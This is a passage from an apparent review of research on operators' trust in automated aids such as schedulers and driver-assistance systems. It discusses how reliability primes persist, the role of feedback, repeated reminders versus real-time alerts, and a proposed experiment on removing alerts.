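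Early undertrust has lasting consequences. An operator who switches the scheduler off in her first week and plans by hand from then on may later hear that it is better than she thought, but by then she has already spent hours planning and missed the practice she would have had with it.

### What keeps a first impression alive

The effect of a favourable prime lasts longer when failures are rare, as it did for the drivers on the quiet Maryland motorway. The effect of either a favourable or an unfavourable prime will persist if an operator doesn't learn how the scheduler's plans turned out. It may also persist if her trust determines how often she checks. A manager could stop trust from determining how much evidence operators see by requiring everyone to check every fifth plan.

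Feedback does not always make trust match an aid's reliability, however. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants received immediate feedback on their performance while using an aid whose reliability changed from block to block. The aid's initial reliability affected how much they trusted it. After that, their performance rose and fell with its reliability, but their trust did not. Participants formed their first impression by using the aid, not from a prime, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about priming. But it suggests that people can fail to revise their opinion of an aid even when they see their results.

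One reason may be that the feedback was about the answers people reached with the aid. Someone who learns that she answered 80% of a block correctly has to work out how much of that was due to the aid. Showing her the aid's own record, for example "14 of the last 20 recommendations were right", would be a more direct way to correct a prime.

A favourable prime usually lasts until the operator sees the automation fail. Yang and colleagues found that failures lower trust by more than successes raise it, so an inflated opinion of the automation should generally fall faster than a low one recovers. The false reliability figures fit this pattern. The malfunction at Ulm suggests, however, that an operator who already knows why a failure might happen may not lower her trust much when it does. This is good calibration if she had allowed for such failures from the start, but if they turn out to be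 far more common than she had heard, the explanation could lead her to excuse too many of them.

### Repeating a prime during the task

Clare proposed repeating primes during missions because their effect seemed to have faded, but the evidence for that was doubtful. The study of cruise control gives a better reason to repeat them. If drivers forget the system limits they never encounter, reminders could keep that knowledge available. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* recommends showing such reminders periodically on the car's display.

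Repeating an overall judgment is harder to justify. "80% of the scheduler's plans are sound" contains no more information the tenth time than the first. Suppose an operator gives the statement as much weight as ten trials of her own. If she hears it ten times and treats each repetition as new evidence, it will weigh as much as 100 trials. If the scheduler's reliability then falls to 40%, her estimate after 20 more plans will be 73%, compared with 53% if she had counted the statement once. The repetition would make her slower to notice that the statement was out of date.

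A reminder of a specific limit carries less of this risk, because it tells her when to be careful without changing her general opinion of the scheduler. Its timing can also depend on her recent experience. A driver who met fog last week doesn't need a reminder about it, but she probably would after a year without any.

A repeated prime becomes an in-task alert when its timing gives the operator information about current conditions. "The cameras work badly in fog" is a prime if it appears every tenth drive, whether at the start or halfway through. It becomes an alert when it is shown because a sensor has just detected fog. A simple test is whether the designer could have scheduled the message in advance. If so, it is a prime, because its timing carries no information about current conditions. A reminder timed by how long it has been since the driver last met fog also counts as a prime, since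 it depends on what she is likely to have forgotten and not on the road ahead.

Drivers may mistake a priming reminder for a real-time alert. A driver who reads a reminder about fog on a clear morning may see no fog, conclude that the display is unreliable, and then ignore a real alert. Designers who use both could show reminders only while the car is parked and show only real-time alerts during the drive.

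### After an alert is withdrawn

The same question applies to alerts. An operator may rely on the scheduler more sensibly while alerts are on, and the improvement may or may not last once the alerts stop. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly.

The digital tutor that Boelhouwer and colleagues tested comes closest to showing how long an effect lasts, since drivers had it only in the first of three sessions, but the analysis can't show whether its advantage shrank afterwards. The tutor also explained situations to drivers, which a brief alert does not do. Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment is a weaker test of duration because the text message would reappear if people's trust became miscalibrated again, and the storm lasted only nine inspections.

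Either result is plausible. Suppose an operator checks 30 of every 100 plans that the scheduler makes while radio links are down without an alert, and 80 with one. If she has learned that plans are often bad when links are down, she will keep checking them after the alert is removed. If she has learned only to check when the alert sounds, she might then check fewer than 30, because she has come to take silence as a sign that all is well. Telling her that the alert is off would remove that false reassurance, but it would not teach her which plans to check.

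An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving one group of operators alerts during a first period of bad conditions and none during a second, a week or more later. Another group would work without alerts in both periods, to account for changes in behaviour that come with practice. The second period would need bad conditions because leaving everything to the automation is sensible while it works well, so doing so would not show whether an operator remembers when to stop.
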